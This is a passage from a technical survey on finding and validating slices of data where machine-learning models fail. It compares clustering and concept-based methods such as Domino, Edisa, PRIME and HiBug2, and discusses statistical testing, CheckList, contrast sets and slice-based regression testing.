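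For slices caused by a misleading correlation, Domino's mixture model did worse than a much simpler method, which sorts inputs by correct and predicted class and treats each combination as a slice. If a model relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, most of the collapsed lungs it misses will have no drain, so "collapsed lung, predicted healthy" is already nearly the right slice. This check takes almost no work, so it makes sense to do it before any clustering. The mixture model did better on rare and mislabelled slices of natural images, where it scored 0.639 on the ten-image measure, about twice the score of the next-best method.

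### Naming clusters of text by their linguistic features

*Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) adapted this approach to text classifiers. Its mixture model, Edisa, accounts for how wrong each prediction was. If a sentence is grammatical and the classifier gives "grammatical" a probability of 30%, the error is 0.7. A confident mistake and a near miss can therefore end up in different clusters.

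The names come from a separate step. A program checks each input for 38 features, including length, negation, superlatives and mentions of religion. For each cluster with many errors, a permutation test compares how common each feature is inside and outside the cluster. The test repeatedly shuffles which inputs belong to the cluster and records how often the shuffled clusters show a difference as large as the real one. The program reports a feature if it is more common inside the cluster and p is below 0.05. In one of the paper's examples of systematic errors, the classifier accepted ungrammatical sentences with an extra preposition, such as "It is Kim on whom Sandy relies on".

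At this cutoff, one or two of the 38 features will pass for each cluster by chance. A more serious problem is that Edisa encourages clusters whose members share a correct class and a prediction, while the test compares each cluster with all other inputs. A feature may therefore pass only because it is typical of the class, as "nobody" is of contradictions. Comparing the cluster with other inputs of the same class would avoid this, much as Domino's subtraction does.

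Hua and colleagues tested whether the clusters recover errors with a known feature. On average across nine datasets, Edisa found 59% of these errors and Domino found 54%, both with a precision of about 19%. This precision is hard to interpret because, by the paper's description, errors with the known feature made up at least half of each test set, so random selection should already have reached 50%.

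Another experiment used the clusters, without naming them, to flag inputs in new, unlabelled data that a classifier would probably get wrong. For BERT classifiers, 63% of the inputs that Edisa flagged were errors on average, compared with 51% both for Domino and for picking the inputs on which the classifier was least confident, and 31% for picking at random. Clusters can thus help predict errors even if nobody can say what their members have in common.

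### Do nearby embeddings share concepts?

Clustering assumes that inputs with similar embeddings have something in common that a person could name. Rezaei and colleagues, who developed the tag-based method PRIME, tested this on CelebA, where each portrait has labels for 40 attributes. They measured how far apart pairs of portraits were in CLIP's embedding space:

| Attributes the pair shares | Average distance | Chance of being farther apart than a random pair |
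|---|---|---|
| Any number | 9.49 | 50% |
| At least 3 | 9.23 | 42% |
| At least 5 | 8.89 | 34% |
| At least 7 | 8.32 | 25% |

Portraits that shared more attributes were closer together on average, but only slightly. Even pairs that shared five or more attributes were farther apart than a random pair about a third of the time. In CUB-200, a set of bird pictures with 312 attributes, this was still true 30% of the time for pairs that shared at least 15. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that clusters will inevitably include irrelevant images.

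Distance can be a poor guide to whether a group can be separated. Suppose half of the images have glasses, and each image's embedding has 100 independent numbers. Glasses raise one number by 4 and leave the other 99 unchanged. Within each group, with or without glasses, every number has a standard deviation of 1. Two images with glasses will be farther apart than a random pair more than 40% of the time, because the other 99 numbers account for most of the distance. But a cutoff on the number that glasses raise would sort about 98% of the images correctly. Domino also uses the labels and predictions, which this experiment leaves out.

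A second experiment is more directly relevant to naming clusters. The researchers took the 50 images nearest to a random portrait and counted the attributes that at least 80% of them had, finding 2.9 on average. They then searched by attribute and found that a typical portrait shared 7.6 attributes with at least 50 others. For birds, the figures were 1.5 and 12.3. Starting from the attributes therefore lets an analyst form groups that can be described in much more detail. The comparison is biased towards the attributes, because the second search maximises the number of shared attributes. It also ignores anything the nearest images share that isn't among the 40 labels, such as the background.

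### PRIME's description scores

Rezaei and colleagues also compared PRIME's descriptions with Domino's, after adjusting both methods to return similar numbers of groups. They used an image-text model such as CLIP to measure how well each description matched each image, and computed three scores:

- The average match between a description and the images in its group, which should be high.
- The standard deviation of these matches, which should be low if the description fits all the images about equally well.
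- The AUC for telling images in the group from other images of the same class by how well they match the description.

PRIME did better on all three measures across the datasets. Its higher average match is notable because Domino chooses its phrases by their similarity to the images in the same kind of embedding space. But PRIME's descriptions include the class name, as in "a photo of ape black branch", while Domino's published phrases often do not, as in "a photo of the arctic" for foxes. Mentioning a fox probably improves the match with any picture of a fox. The AUC is fairer because all the images it compares belong to the same class.

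None of the three scores measures whether the groups contain the model's important errors. PRIME also has an advantage by design, because it forms each group by its tags, so the description fits as long as the tagger is right. The AUC then mostly tests whether the image-text model agrees with the tagger. PRIME also chose the scores, and an image-text model may not judge descriptions as people would. The next section discusses a user study of Domino's slices that addresses that question more directly.

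*LLM as Dataset Analyst* (2024) used a language model to find attributes and compared the resulting slices with Domino's on six broad ImageNet categories. It reports an average error rate of 47.4% for its slices, about four points higher than for Domino's. It also criticises Domino's descriptions for losing their meaning or omitting the class. The missing class is easy to fix, since Domino subtracts the class average by design and a program can add the class name back.

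### Direct comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Konforti and colleagues ran Domino and HiBug2's tag search on the same ordinary image classifiers. The table shows how much of the best-matching group belonged to a known error slice, counting either the ten highest-ranked images or the whole group:

| Dataset | Domino, top ten | HiBug2, top ten | Domino, whole group | HiBug2, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
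| Waterbirds | 53% | 25% | 5% | 25% |
| CelebA | 61% | 60% | 49% | 58% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 75% | 40% | 58% | 34% |
| Sums of two digits | 44% | 55% | 14% | 55% |

Domino averages 58% against HiBug2's 45% when only the top ten images in each group are counted, but 32% against 43% when the whole group is counted. On Waterbirds, about half of the images at the centre of Domino's cluster came from the known slice, but hardly any of the rest did. An analyst who looks only at the most typical images can therefore easily get too favourable an impression of a cluster. Many papers report only the top ten, which favours methods that rank their members. A set of tags either applies to an image or doesn't, so HiBug2's "top ten" are probably an arbitrary sample, which would explain why its two figures are so similar.

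As mentioned earlier, HiBug2 had correct concept labels in this test but had to search all classes together.

Zhang and colleagues report very different figures in the GH-ESD paper, where Domino scored a perfect 1.00 for the top ten on Waterbirds. The validation data may explain much of the gap. Birds and backgrounds are not linked in the official validation set. Konforti and colleagues replaced that set with training images, in which they are linked, so waterbirds on land were rarer and probably harder to find. Chen and colleagues had already warned that differences in workflow make it hard to compare methods fairly.

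Zhang and colleagues also tested a cluster-first method called FACTS. According to Ghosh and colleagues, FACTS first amplifies a model's biases and then clusters the images. On NICO++, a dataset in which the researchers linked each class of object to a particular setting, the top-ten scores when that link was strongest were 0.27 for Domino, 0.62 for FACTS, 0.54 for LADDER and 0.69 for GH-ESD. On Zhang and colleagues' own object-detection benchmark, FACTS scored 0.28, HiBug 0.31 and HiBug2 0.63, all below GH-ESD. The low score for FACTS is unsurprising, because it had to treat a whole image as wrong if the model got any object in it wrong.

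On each benchmark, two methods of the same family score more than 30 points apart. HiBug and HiBug2 both start from tags, and Domino and FACTS both start from clusters. So the choice of embedding or tags can matter as much as the choice between clusters and named concepts.

Zhang and colleagues also used the slices to repair classifiers. On Waterbirds, all four methods led to similar accuracy on the worst group, between 88.9% and 90.4%. On CelebA, the two cluster-first methods did worse, with 82.7% for Domino and 60.0% for FACTS, compared with 87.8% for LADDER and 88.2% for GH-ESD. The repair procedure for LADDER was different, so its result is not strictly comparable.

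### Coverage and redundancy

A mixture model assigns every input to a cluster, so the clusters cover all the errors until the analyst chooses which ones to report. Named concepts cover only the errors that the concept list can describe. The wider coverage of clusters is less useful than it seems, because a cluster without a clear theme does not explain the errors it contains. Most published comparisons measure whether a method recovers known slices, and give little information about what share of all the errors it covers.

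Clusters are usually less redundant than word and concept descriptions. Domino returns at most 25 groups, whereas HiBug2 returned thousands of tags and combinations on the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues. Clustering can still split one failure into more than one group. Domino's descriptions for foxes included both "a photo of the arctic" and "a photo of the antarctic", which very likely refer to the same kind of picture. Clustering can also be too restrictive when an input is difficult for two reasons. Edisa puts each input in only one cluster, so a long sentence with a negation counts toward either length or negation, while a concept search can count it toward both.

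### Stability and cost

Clustering results depend on the random starting point and the settings. In a comparison by Konforti and colleagues, the standard deviation of Domino's top-ten score over five runs ranged from 3 to 12 points, depending on the dataset. HiBug2's score did not change between runs, because its search has no random step once the tags are fixed. A different tagger could still change the results, but when Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT with Gemini in HiBug2, its top-ten score remained 0.63.

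Edisa shows how much the settings can matter on a small dataset. Before clustering, it compresses the embeddings to fewer numbers. On a grammar test with 1,043 sentences, it flagged the following inputs as likely errors:

| Numbers per embedding | Inputs flagged | Of these, actually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 78 | 44% |
| 128 | 38 | 63% |
| 256 | 4 | 25% |
| 1,024 (no compression) | 1 | 0% |

On a test set about five times as large, the same settings made little difference, and between 54% and 60% of the flagged inputs were wrong. Hua and colleagues recommend fitting the clusters on at least twice as many inputs as one wants to check.

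Some later methods need fewer arbitrary choices. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) represents each input by how the training examples influenced the model's behaviour on it. The user sets a maximum accuracy and a minimum size, and the program keeps splitting clusters until each one meets both conditions or becomes too small. The method beat Domino on Domino's own benchmark in every setting except mislabelled brain-wave recordings. Its embeddings don't share a space with text, so Domino's way of naming clusters doesn't work with them.

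Clustering generally takes less compute than HiBug2's tagging, because it needs only one embedding per input. Domino needs only the model's predictions, so it also works for models available only through an online service. But in a specialist field, naming the clusters can require a new embedding model. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained one on 89,651 pairs of chest X-rays and reports, and another on 6,254 brain-wave recordings with doctors' notes. If the automatic names are poor, someone also has to look through the clusters, and their time can easily cost more than tagging.

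### Failures that nobody expected

The main argument for clusters is that they can group errors that the concept list has no name for. The radiologist who noticed the missing chest drains had no label for them to search by, and simple clustering largely separated the same images.

Clusters also depend on assumptions, because they can only separate examples by properties that the embedding represents. CLIP learned from pictures and captions on the web, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that its biases may make some groups of people less likely to show up as an error slice. They also worry that a tool like Domino could give developers a false sense of security. A property missing from the embedding is harder to notice than a concept missing from a list, because a person can read the list but not the embedding.

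Language models can now propose many concepts that an analyst would not have thought of. GH-ESD drew one set of hypotheses from a language model's general knowledge of what makes the task hard, and another from descriptions of the images. The first set alone scored 0.62 for the top ten, the second 0.21, and the two together 0.73. General knowledge accounted for most of the result, but the image descriptions added failures that it had missed. The experts who defined the benchmark's known failures may have drawn on similar general knowledge, so the test probably understates how much the descriptions help in finding unexpected failures.

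### When to use both

Named concepts are necessary when people have to act on a description. A developer can check whether "bicycle partly hidden by a person" fits an image, search a new collection for it, combine it with "at night", or ask an image generator for examples. New inputs can also be assigned to a cluster, but only with the same embedding and the same fitted clustering model. Replacing a cluster with a phrase that describes it loses information. When Rezaei and colleagues used Domino's phrases to collect matching images from unseen data, those images were easier for the model than the images in the original clusters.

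Clusters may be enough when the inputs stay within one system, for example to flag risky predictions or to weight training data. They may also be useful for regression testing, in which developers check whether a change has broken something that used to work. *CASPER* (2026) uses slices to prioritize such tests in systems built on language models. Developers could group a fixed set of test inputs into clusters and try to name a cluster only when performance on it gets worse.

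For a full error analysis, it makes sense to begin with the concepts, because they are easier to check, and then cluster the errors that no reported concept covers. If an analyst recognises a theme in one of these clusters, they can add it to the concept list. A tagger can then mark it in all the inputs, including those the model got right, so that the analyst can compute an ordinary error rate, which guards against the "ducks" mistake.

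CB-SLICE, the method of Konforti and colleagues, combines concept descriptions and clustering more closely by grouping errors according to the concepts that a model predicted. In the test with sums of digits, it found a group of errors in which the model read a 3 on the right as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6. The concept list contained only the digits and the colour red, so the method could show which digits the model confused but not why. The researchers suspect that the model mistakes certain ways of writing a 3 for a 2.

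Naming methods can describe even a coherent cluster poorly. Konforti and colleagues applied two other naming methods to one of their clusters, which consisted of pictures of women the model had misclassified as men. Bias-to-Text produced "native", and Domino's naming step produced "man", which repeats the model's mistake instead of describing the pictures.

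## Testing whether a description is right

The data that suggested a description cannot confirm it, because the search chose those inputs partly for their errors. A proper test has four steps:

1. Write the description as a rule that two people would apply in the same way.
2. Collect fresh inputs that match the rule, whether or not the model gets them right.
3. Measure the error rate on these inputs and on similar inputs that don't match, and calculate the uncertainty.
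4. Look for counterexamples. If they suggest a better rule, test that rule on fresh inputs too.

### From a description to a rule

Suppose a search suggests that a model "has trouble counting in crowded pictures". People will disagree about which pictures are crowded, but they can apply the rule "the question is how many animals or objects there are, and the picture has at least ten people in it".

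In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) gave their study participants similar advice, rejecting "small tennis rackets" as ambiguous and suggesting "tennis rackets designed for children" instead. Even a clear description needs a decision about borderline cases. For "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers required at least one person in the picture, and food either in the person's hand or in the giraffe's mouth. For text, the rule can be a query. Yuan and colleagues' iSEA tool lets users define a concept as a list of words and phrases and combine it with other conditions.

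Whoever applies the rule should not know which inputs the model got wrong. Otherwise they may, without noticing, decide that a borderline input fits the rule because they know the model got it wrong.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose 40 fresh questions match the rule and the model gets 16 of them wrong, an error rate of 40%. The Wilson interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from this figure. It contains every rate that would put the observed result within *z* standard errors, with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval:

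$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p$ = 0.4 and *n* = 40, the Wilson interval runs from about 26% to 55%. The simpler formula $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ gives nearly the same answer here but fails when $\hat p$ is near 0 or 1. For 0 errors in 40, it gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 9%. *CausalVerify* (2026) uses Wilson intervals in a test of whether language models can repair failed data analyses. When told that an analysis had failed, the models fixed 41 of 136, or 30.1%, with an interval from 23.1% to 38.3%.

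If the model's overall error rate is 10%, even the lower end of the example's interval is far above it, so the model does have trouble with these questions. We cannot be sure that the gap between the two error rates exceeds 20 points, because a true error rate of 28% on these questions would also fit the data. With 160 errors in 400 matches, the interval would shrink to between 35% and 45%, which would be enough to show that the gap exceeds 20 points.

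Besides the overall error rate, a useful comparison is the error rate on questions that fit only part of the description. Suppose the model also gets 30 of 200 counting questions wrong when the picture shows fewer than ten people. That is 15%, so the error rate is 25 points higher for crowded pictures, with an interval of about 10 to 41 points. If other questions about crowded pictures also had an error rate of 40%, "counting" would not belong in the description.

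An analyst who tests 20 descriptions on fresh data should still correct for 20 tests, but not for the millions of combinations in the original search, because that search did not use the fresh data.

### Looking for counterexamples

The model got 24 of the 40 matching questions right. These correct answers don't refute the description, which only predicts a higher error rate, but they may help to improve it. If the people stand behind the animals or objects in most of the 24 pictures the model got right, and in front of them in most of the 16 it got wrong, the real difficulty may be partly hidden objects. An analyst can check this with counting questions about partly hidden objects in pictures without a crowd. The new description would come from the same 40 questions, so it needs to be tested on a fresh sample.

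Johnson and colleagues point out that most existing tools retrieve examples similar to those that support the user's hypothesis. They suggest retrieving examples that contradict it, which might counteract the tendency to look only for confirmation, but they did not test this.

### How often people's descriptions are correct

Few studies of slice discovery check whether people's descriptions are true. Johnson and colleagues did so with a model that detects objects in everyday photographs. They chose five kinds of object (aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and counted a photograph as an error when the model failed to detect the object in it.

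For each kind of object, the researchers produced four slices with each of three methods, for 60 slices in all. The methods were Domino, PlaneSpot (which clusters the model's own internal representation of each image together with its confidence), and, for comparison, random sampling of errors. Fifteen computer science students each saw the 20 most typical images from each of 12 slices, without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they described one group on which they thought the model did badly and marked the images that matched their description. Three students saw each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

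To test a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank other photographs of the object by their similarity to the description. They checked the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched. They found at least 15 matches for 136 of the hypotheses and excluded the rest. For comparison, they used the 100 images closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy was more than 20 points lower on the matching images than on the comparison images.

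By this standard, 70 of the 136 hypotheses (51%) were correct. The share was 35% for random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant (p = 0.0007). Students found both algorithms' slices easier to describe than random errors, and marked about 13 of the 20 images as matching, compared with about 9 for random errors. PlaneSpot's slices therefore seemed as clear as Domino's, although they led to fewer correct hypotheses.

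The percentages depend heavily on how one finds the matching images and what one compares them with. The researchers tried three versions:

| Matching images | Comparison | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the description | Closest to the object's name | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| Closest to the description | All images of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
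| Closer to the description than to the object's name | All images of the object | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

CLIP tends to rank clear, prominent views first. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 images closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli images. A hypothesis with 60% accuracy on its matching images would therefore count as correct when compared with the 88% figure, with a gap of 28 points, but wrong when compared with the 58% figure. When there are enough matches, a random sample of the data avoids this problem. Domino came first in every version, so its lead is more certain than any of the percentages.

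### Why a slice chosen for its errors misleads

Johnson and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between how many of a slice's images fit its description and the size of the accuracy gap. Many earlier studies had assumed that a slice is useful if people can find a description that fits most of its images. Among the algorithms' slices, hypotheses that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses. About 85 hypotheses are enough to rule out a strong correlation, but not a weak one.

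A description can fit every image in a slice and still mislead readers about where the model fails. In an invented example, 200 photographs show giraffes with people, and the model misses the giraffe in 30 of them, which is its usual error rate of 15%. An algorithm that looks for similar images with many errors might select 14 of the misses and 6 of the successes. A reader then sees 20 photographs of giraffes with people and an error rate of 70%, even though the model does no worse on giraffes with people than on any other group. Looking at the 20 images more carefully will not reveal the problem, because it comes from which photographs the algorithm selected.

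The same problem affects some current checks on language models. *ProbeLLM* (2026) clusters a model's failures and has a language model describe each cluster. In one of its human evaluations, people see several failures from a cluster and judge whether the description is faithful and specific. This can catch a description that doesn't fit the failures, but it can't show whether the model succeeds on most other inputs that fit the description.

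Readers may disagree about what a slice shows. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from the two algorithms. For one slice, they all wrote that the model missed broccoli on pizza. All three descriptions differed for 30% of the slices. When people disagree, it makes sense to test each description, since more than one may be correct.

A study of 15 students can show that plausible descriptions are wrong often enough to justify testing them. But it can't establish how often a radiologist's descriptions of X-rays would be wrong, because domain experts may notice features that students miss, or have firmer expectations that mislead them. The study also covers only one model and 20 slices from each source. Its significance tests compared individual hypotheses, although each student wrote several and up to three students described the same slice, so the p-values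 somewhat overstate the evidence.

### Finding matches with fewer labels

If one input in 500 matches a rule, someone has to examine about 20,000 inputs to find 40 matches. Active learning can reduce this work. A small classifier is trained to recognise matching inputs from a few labelled examples. It then selects the inputs whose labels would improve it most, a person labels them, and the classifier is retrained with the new labels.

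Zhang and colleagues tested this on toxic comments in their paper on active slice discovery. They represented each comment by the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. Asking for labels on the comments the classifier was least certain about worked better than asking for labels on random ones. For some slices, 2% to 10% of the labels gave accuracy comparable to using all of them. For comments with "disagree" reactions, the best result was 85.8% accuracy after 250 of 12,504 labels, with a neural network that needed careful tuning. A simpler classifier using features from a sparse autoencoder reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels.

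These accuracies are hard to judge because the paper does not report how common the slices are. If 15% of comments had the reaction, a classifier that always answered "no" would be right 85% of the time. The paper also reports each method's highest accuracy on the test data, but someone using the method wouldn't know in advance when to stop. The slices were existing categories, so the experiment shows how little effort it takes to train a classifier to recognise a known group, not whether it can find an unknown weakness.

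The labels collected while training the classifier are unsuitable for measuring an error rate, because the classifier mostly selects borderline cases for labeling. A better plan is to run the finished classifier, then have a person check one random sample of its likely matches and another of the inputs it rejected. The second sample shows what kinds of match the classifier misses.

### Changing one thing and keeping the rest

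Confirming a gap doesn't establish its cause. In the counting example, pictures with crowds may also be darker or show smaller animals. To test whether the people matter, an analyst can erase them from the 40 pictures and leave everything else, including the right answer, unchanged. Any edit can change some of the model's answers, so as a control the analyst can also make an edit that should make no difference, such as erasing a similar area of empty background.

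| Edit | Errors before | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the people | 16 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Erase empty background | 16 | 4 | 3 | 15 |

In these invented results, erasing the people corrects 12 errors and creates 2. If the edit had no systematic effect, each change would be equally likely to correct an error or create one, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 1.3% of the time. The people therefore contribute to the errors. They may hide the animals, or the model may be counting them as animals. Another edit would be needed to distinguish these explanations.

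The control edit corrected 4 of the 16 errors, or 25%. An analyst who edited only the errors might take this for a real effect, because the test would not show whether the edit also caused errors on pictures the model had gotten right. The Errudite experiment described earlier has the same weakness, because Wu and colleagues removed distracting names only from questions the model had answered wrongly. Making the opposite edit also helps. If crowds cause errors, adding people to uncrowded pictures should raise the error rate.

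#### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned such edits into a general procedure for testing language systems, called CheckList. It has three kinds of test:

- A *minimum functionality test* uses many simple inputs with known answers. A template such as "I didn't love the food", with interchangeable negations, verbs and nouns, yields a large number of sentences.
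- An *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another.
- A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a complaint about an airline should not make its predicted sentiment more positive.

Only the first kind needs labelled inputs, but a model can pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong answer twice.

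In a 2019 test, commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed on 100%, 90.4% and 100% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". This is strong evidence that the services mishandle this kind of negation, because the sentences are short and contain little else that could cause an error.

Invariance tests are harder to interpret, because a model may be sensitive to edits in general rather than to the concept being changed. Changing a place name changed the Google service's prediction in 20.8% of tweets, but replacing neutral words such as "the" and "that" with other neutral words changed it in 16.2%, and swapping people's names changed it in 15.1%. Most of the effect of changing place names therefore seems to be a general sensitivity to edits. The neutral-word test serves as a control here, although Ribeiro and colleagues present it as a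 test in its own right.

These services are long out of date, but the method is still in use. *AutoTestForge* (2025) lists versions for translation, hate speech and clinical text, and later systems that use language models to help with the tests. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies the same kinds of test to in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

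#### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) have experts edit a test input slightly, usually so that the right answer changes, whereas CheckList's invariance tests keep it the same. For example, an expert changes "two" dogs to "three" in a statement about a pair of photographs. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. The model's *consistency* is the share of contrast sets in which it gets every item right.

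The researchers built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. Four of the results are:

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited inputs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| NLVR2 | Statements about two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP | Questions that need arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
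| UD English | Sentence structure | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The edited inputs might simply have been harder, so the researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, using examples other team members had edited. Their scores fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points. On film reviews, they fell from 94.3 to 93.9.

The last row shows how contrast sets can test a particular hypothesis. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". Each sentence has only two plausible readings, so random guessing would get both sentences right 25% of the time. The model got both right 17.3% of the time, which suggests that its answers depended mostly on the words before "with" rather than those after it. Ordinary test data rarely contains both versions, so this pattern would be hard to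 find by counting errors.

Most edits took one to three minutes each, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples, though sentence-structure edits took about 15 minutes each. Gardner and colleagues advise against watching a model's answers while making the edits, because this tailors the test to that model's quirks. They also stress that a contrast set can reveal a fault but can't prove there are none, because nobody can try every possible edit.

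Natural-looking edits often change more than one property. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* had people rewrite film reviews to reverse their sentiment without making unnecessary changes. But turning a negative review into a positive one may require several new words, and the test cannot show which of them affected the model's output.

### Changing a concept inside the model

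Some concepts are hard to edit in an image. Removing snow from a photograph of a dog, for instance, means repainting most of the background. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) instead changes the model's internal representation of the image.

For each of 170 concepts, they take 100 images that show it and 100 that don't, and find the direction in the model's internal representation that best separates the two groups. They keep the 168 concepts that they can recognise with at least 70% accuracy. Given a misclassified image *x* with correct class *y*, the program looks for a small combination of concepts that would correct the answer:

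$$\min_{w}\; \mathcal{L}\big(y,\; t(b(x)+wC)\big) + \alpha\lVert w\rVert_1 + \beta\lVert w\rVert_2$$

Here *b*(*x*) is the internal representation, *t* the rest of the model, *C* the concept directions and *w* the amount of each concept to add or remove. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. The last two terms keep the changes small and few. The program cannot add a concept that the image already shows or remove one that is absent.

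One test of the method used 20 models, each trained with a planted false association. In one, every training picture of a dog also showed snow, so the model failed on dogs without snow. The method ranked the planted concept in its top three for 95% of the misclassified images. With the same images and a model trained without the association, the figure was 4%. This control shows that the result depends on what the model learned and not just on what is in the pictures.

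The test was also favourable because the planted concept was on the list and the association was complete. If the right concept is missing from the list, the method returns related ones, which are useful hints but can mislead a reader who takes them literally. Moving the representation in the "snow" direction may also change brightness or "outdoors", and may produce a representation that no real image would produce. Abid and colleagues explain single mistakes, so an analyst would also have to run the method on many errors and then check the suggested concept by measuring error rates or editing real images.

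### What retraining proves

Many papers test their descriptions by collecting training data that matches them and retraining the model. Data matching PREMISE's patterns, for example, improved the model more than randomly chosen sentences did, though some of the improvement may have come from learning different labelling rules. New data can also help for reasons the description doesn't mention. If an analyst adds pictures of giraffes with people, the model may improve because the new pictures are blurred or show giraffes from unusual angles.

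Better controls can exclude some of these explanations. The analyst can retrain the model on the same number of random inputs, and separately on the same number of inputs that a copy of the model got wrong but that don't match the description. If the description is right, training on matching inputs should reduce errors on such inputs more than either alternative does. The analyst can also train on inputs that match a similar description, such as "giraffes with cars". If this reduces the original errors equally well, the presence of people probably doesn't explain them. Each comparison needs several training runs because results vary between runs.

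A failure to improve doesn't refute the description either, because the model may be too small to learn the task, the new labels may be wrong, or there may be too few examples. For a description that only identifies where a model fails, the error rate on fresh matches is more direct evidence and takes much less effort to get. It is worth checking first because, as Johnson and colleagues warn, trying to fix a false weakness may even make the model worse on other groups.

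### Slices as regression tests

Once an analyst has confirmed a description, its matching inputs can serve as a permanent test for new versions of the model. Testing by slice is useful because overall accuracy can rise while performance on some kinds of input falls. *CASPER* reports an example from an agent that repairs software by editing code and running tests. When the researchers replaced the agent's language model, the share of solved problems rose from 56.4% to 63.4%, but performance fell on 13 of 52 slices.

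CASPER computes ten measures from the agent's logs, such as the share of steps spent on testing and how often the agent edited the same file. An evolutionary search then divides 500 software problems into slices of 5 to 19 problems with similar measures and outcomes. CASPER doesn't describe these slices in words or concepts. After a change to the system, it runs one to four problems from each slice on the new version and ranks the slices by how likely the system is to have got worse on them.

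Within a typical slice, 97% to 98% of the outcomes were the same, compared with 74% to 84% for two clustering methods. But the search used these outcomes to form the slices, so the figure doesn't show that the slices would predict the outcome of a new problem. Separating solved problems from unsolved ones would score 100%.

CASPER's ranking scored 8% to 49% higher than a random order on a measure of how early the worsened slices appear. Each figure comes from the best of 12 variants, and on two of the four datasets the worst variant sometimes did worse than random. A random order is also a weak comparison because it doesn't use the new test results, while CASPER may already have run four of the five problems in its smallest slices. Ranking slices by the number of new failures in the sample would be a fairer baseline.

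Selecting slices by their outcomes can also make the new version look worse by chance. If the old version solved every problem in a slice, the new one can only match it or do worse, and CASPER's evaluation counts any increase in failures as a regression. Running the old version a second time would show how many slices seem to get worse by chance. The same check works for slices described in words, which have the advantage that developers can add new matching inputs when the old ones are no longer a fair test.
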